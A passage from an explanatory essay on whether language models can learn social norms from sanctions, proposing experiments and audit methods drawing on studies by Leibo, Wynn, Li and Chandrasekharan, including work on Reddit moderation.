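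The two groups therefore largely agree about what a norm is but disagree about whether completing patterns is enough to learn one. On Leibo's theory, remembering that someone's action met with disapproval should make that action less likely, and newcomers should pick up a group's norms by watching its sanctions. Wynn and colleagues expect models to keep copying quirks until researchers build systems that can work out what a sanction was for.

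The memory-only baseline looks like evidence against Leibo and colleagues' theory, because the newcomer's record included the refusals and it still broke the rule. They could reply that people have to learn which signals count as disapproval. In a model's training text, "No response" might often mean that a server was down. Researchers could replace it with a message that is plainly disapproving but doesn't name the rule, such as "We don't talk to people who write like that." Leibo's theory would gain support if the newcomer then learned the rule and dropped the quirks, while Wynn's explanation would look more plausible if it kept copying everything.

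A second test would keep the members' messages the same but change which feature earns an answer, much as the glubbing experiment kept the frequencies the same but changed the grades. Both members would put a lightning symbol and a star in every message. In half of the runs they would answer only messages with a lightning symbol, and in the other half only messages with a star. A newcomer that learns from sanctions should end up using a different symbol in each half, while one that only imitates members would use both symbols in every run.

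Training is a third source of evidence, because Leibo's theory predicts that repeated experience turns into habit. Li and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model on 33 of their rules and tested it on the other 17. Its success rate rose from 0 to at most 13.7 percent, and it still learned almost nothing from watching others. This result only slightly favours Wynn and colleagues' view, because the model was small and the training was short.

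Under Leibo's theory, a model that only completes patterns may still have a norm, since people's norms may work the same way. An auditor would then look for learned patterns of disapproval, for example by checking whether the model objects when others break the rule. But a model's objections may not predict its own behaviour. When Li and colleagues trained their model only to judge other characters' moves, its accuracy on new rules rose from 53 to 80 percent, but its success rate at following them stayed at zero.

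### Rules that nobody breaks

A rule that everyone obeys produces no sanctions. The members in Wynn's debates always complied, so the newcomer could discover that they enforced a rule only by breaking it and being refused. Li and colleagues avoided this by making sure that at least one other character broke the rule during every learning period. Chandrasekharan and colleagues call rules that nobody has broken "passive norms". A subreddit may strongly oppose television spoilers, but if nobody has posted one, the subreddit's classifier has no removals from which to learn this.

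An auditor should therefore report how often a behaviour occurred as well as how often it drew a sanction. If a subreddit contains ten thousand spoilers and moderators have removed none, the moderators probably tolerate spoilers. If it contains no spoilers, we can't tell from the lack of removals whether moderators would tolerate them.

Some sanctions also fall on people who have done nothing wrong. Moderators often remove all the replies to an offending comment along with the comment itself. Chandrasekharan and colleagues excluded more than a million such replies, nearly a quarter of the removed comments they had collected. Silence is harder to interpret. In Wynn's debates it always means the newcomer broke the rule, but on a real forum a post may go unanswered because it was dull or because no one was online.

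Training text seldom includes writing that was removed or rejected for breaking a rule. If moderators remove a Reddit comment, a copy of the site made a week later has only a label in its place. Similarly, a corpus of published papers lacks the ones that reviewers rejected. The training data for a model trained on the Reddit copy would include the many violations that moderators missed but few of those they caught.

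An auditor can break a rule on purpose more easily with a model than in a community. For example, the auditor could add an insult to one draft of a research paper and a recipe to another, then ask the model to review both. The model would probably recommend cutting either one, so the auditor should compare the reasons in its reviews. If the reviews describe the recipe as irrelevant and the insult as unacceptable, the model has at least learned to object to them differently. An auditor who only observes ordinary use may never see this difference, just as Claude's resistance appeared mainly when users asked for something harmful.
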